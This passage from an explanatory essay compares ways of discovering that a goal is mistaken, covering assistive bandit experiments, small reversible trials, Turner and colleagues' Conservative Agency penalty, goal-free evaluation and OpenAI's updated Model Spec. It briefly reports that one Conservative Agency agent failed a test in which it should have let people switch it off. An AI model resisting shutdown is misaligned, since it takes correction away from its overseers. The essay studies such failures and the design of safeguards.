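| Usually picks the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
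| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Thompson sampling picks each arm as often as the player thinks it likely to be the best. It works well alone, but its choices are partly random, so the robot learns little from any one of them. The Gittins index is close to the best solo strategy, which leaves the robot almost nothing to improve. The robot could have avoided doing worse than that player by copying its choices, and Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss to their approximate training method. A fifth player, based on a model of human behaviour, gained with either robot.

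A resident who writes to the council the morning after a bad bus journey resembles the win-stay, lose-shift player. Her neighbour, who waits a year before judging the plan, may judge it more wisely, but the council learns less from him about what each change did. The comparison is loose because Chan and colleagues tested no real people, only players that followed simple formulas.

In the assistive bandit, the robot can surprise the human by making her try something she would never have chosen. But she still learns by experiencing the result herself, so the robot arranges first-hand experience rather than replacing it. The model also makes this experience quick and repeatable, since each pull of an arm lasts one round, she feels the payoff at once, and the arms are the same afterwards. Closing a city's bus stops to see what happens would take much longer, and the effects would be harder to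 undo.

### Small, reversible trials

The council could get first-hand experience more easily by closing the stops in one district for six months and leaving the shelters standing. It would notice the problem with the lorries within days. It might also discover the problem with the unpredictable buses if someone asked residents why they were still tired.

In 2006, Stockholm tried something similar on a larger scale. For seven months it charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city, then stopped and held a referendum. Polls before the trial had found most residents opposed. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial, and a narrow majority of city voters chose to keep the charge. Some had presumably discovered that they liked emptier streets, though others may only have got used to paying.

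A trial has to last long enough for the slowest effects to appear, and six months is too short to see a corner shop lose its elderly customers. It also has to include enough people to reveal rare harms. If a harm affects one resident in 1,000, a trial with 500 residents has a 39% chance of including anyone affected, while a trial with 5,000 has a 99% chance. Some effects appear only when the whole city adopts the plan, such as when every district diverts its lorries into the next. Comparing the trial district with a similar one would help the council avoid blaming the plan for problems caused by a hard winter.

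An AI could also help keep the city reversible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat goal refinement as a repeated game between designers and an AI. A correction comes too late if the AI has already broken something irreplaceable, so they penalise actions that change the AI's ability to pursue other goals:

adjusted reward = R − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing).

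R is the reward for the stated goal, Qᵢ is how well the AI could still achieve some other goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, three other goals are each worth 10 if the AI does nothing, and selling a bus depot would reduce them to 4, 7 and 10. The total change is 9 out of 30, or 0.3, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.2. If the sale raised R by only 0.1 by improving the commute, the AI would keep the depot.

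The other goals can be random, because an action that rules out many goals will often rule out the right one too. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to make an agent in small grid worlds avoid side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck. One version looked only one step ahead, so it failed a test in which it should have let people switch it off. Grid worlds are far simpler than cities, where almost every useful action rules out something.

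The penalty reveals nothing about the council's target. It keeps the depot available until somebody finds out that the target was wrong.

### Evaluators who don't know the goal

In 1972, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation. Evaluators normally begin by asking what a programme is meant to achieve, then tend to look for that and treat everything else as a side effect. Scriven wanted them to avoid learning the official goals, find out what the programme was doing, and compare its effects with the needs of the people affected.

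The council could bring in someone from another city and tell her only that traffic arrangements changed in March. She would walk around, ride buses and talk to people. Since nobody had told her about the average commute, she would have no reason to think it mattered more than the noise. She might also hear that people leave home half an hour early every day. The relatives at Stafford were in much the same position, since few of them can have known that the trust had to save £10 million.

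An evaluator who doesn't know the goal can't report whether the AI met it. She also needs a standard for deciding which effects matter, and critics of the method worry that she will use her own. For example, someone who hates cars will write a different report from someone who drives a van. It's also hard to keep the goal from her, because residents may mention it. If the council wants both kinds of evaluation, she should do the goal-free part first, because she can't forget the goal once she has read it.

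AI might make the method cheaper. The council could give an AI the letters and records, leave out the target, and ask what has changed in people's lives, then repeat this with a different model. But the AI could guess the goal from the records, since thousands of journey times and no noise readings would make it obvious. It would also detect little about noise unless the letters mentioned it, whereas a human evaluator can hear the lorries herself.

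### Reflection and advice before acting

The easiest substitute is to think harder before starting. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to help with this. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. It treats instructions as "ordinarily" the clearest signal of what people value, which leaves room for an instruction that its author would regret.

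OpenAI doesn't want models to follow instructions so literally that they fail in cases nobody anticipated, or to take decisions away from people by privately deciding what those people really want. Its new Model Spec therefore asks models to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. For example, a model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should help the user think, and shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will conclude as the user's choice.

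Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to compare job offers. The model can consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided it states that assumption and lets the user correct it. An AI that worked this way could remind the baker how often she had complained about her hours and ask whether a second shop would shorten them, which might help her see her mistake before anyone surveyed a street.

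The Spec also covers users whose new instructions conflict with their earlier ones. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they do. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to make commitments that are harder to override. A model can't easily tell whether a user has learned something since the first instruction or is acting on impulse, and OpenAI's rule leaves that judgment to the user.

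The model has to keep to the limits it has agreed with the user. In Clubic's example of a business trip to London, it may not exceed $4,000 or 24 hours, even if doing so would serve the user. Under such a rule, the council's AI could warn that the target was bad but could not quietly pursue a better one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved its rule about controlling and reporting side effects to a level that users can override, so a councillor in a hurry could switch off the warnings she most needs.

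The Spec is a statement of intent, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect it. Even a model that fully reflected the Spec could tell the council only about consequences the model had thought of. It would probably mention the lorries, and it might mention unpredictable buses, since transport researchers have written about them. On Hume's view, being told about the buses would correct the council's false belief as well as experience could.

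The councillors would still have to predict how they and the residents would feel. Psychologists including Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have found that people often misjudge how strongly and for how long future events will affect them. If Millgram is right that enjoying or disliking something is itself an observation, advice can help people decide what to pay attention to, but they still have to make the observation themselves.

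### Combining the substitutes

| Substitute | Could it reveal a fault nobody had thought of? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated consequences** | Only if the simulator includes more than the goal does | False confidence in whatever it leaves out |
| **AI that helps people find their intent** | It can find missing wishes, but tends to keep the main goal | Influence over what people come to want, and privacy if it watches them |
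| **AI unsure of the goal** | Rarely if the human must already know the goal, more often if the AI tries new options | Rounds spent on options that turn out badly |
| **Reversible trials** | Yes, if the effect is quick and local | Delay, and harm to the people in the trial |
| **Goal-free evaluation** | Yes, if the evaluator can see the effect | An evaluator's time, and no check on delivery |
| **Advice before acting** | Yes, if the adviser knows of similar cases | Time, and the risk that the adviser's view replaces the principal's |

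Trials and goal-free evaluation come closest to passing the test, and both rely on somebody experiencing the result first-hand. The other methods are quicker and can help the council decide what to try first.

The council could use most of these methods in sequence. It could ask an AI how its plan might affect people's lives, drop the worst ideas, and simulate the rest. It could then try one version in a single district without selling anything it might need again. After six months, an evaluator who doesn't know the target could report what has changed. Only then would she open the envelope with the target in it and check the average against independent sensors. The sequence might take a year, which is reasonable for a city-wide traffic plan but far too long for a small task like ordering a pizza.

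Combining methods helps less if they all depend on the same AI. If an adviser, a simulator and an evaluator each miss a given fault half the time, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it about one time in eight. If one model does all three jobs and misses the fault in the same cases each time, all three will miss it half the time, and the council will then have three reports of no fault. Using models from different developers would help a little, but those models learn from much of the same text, so a person observing the street at three in the morning would be a more independent check.
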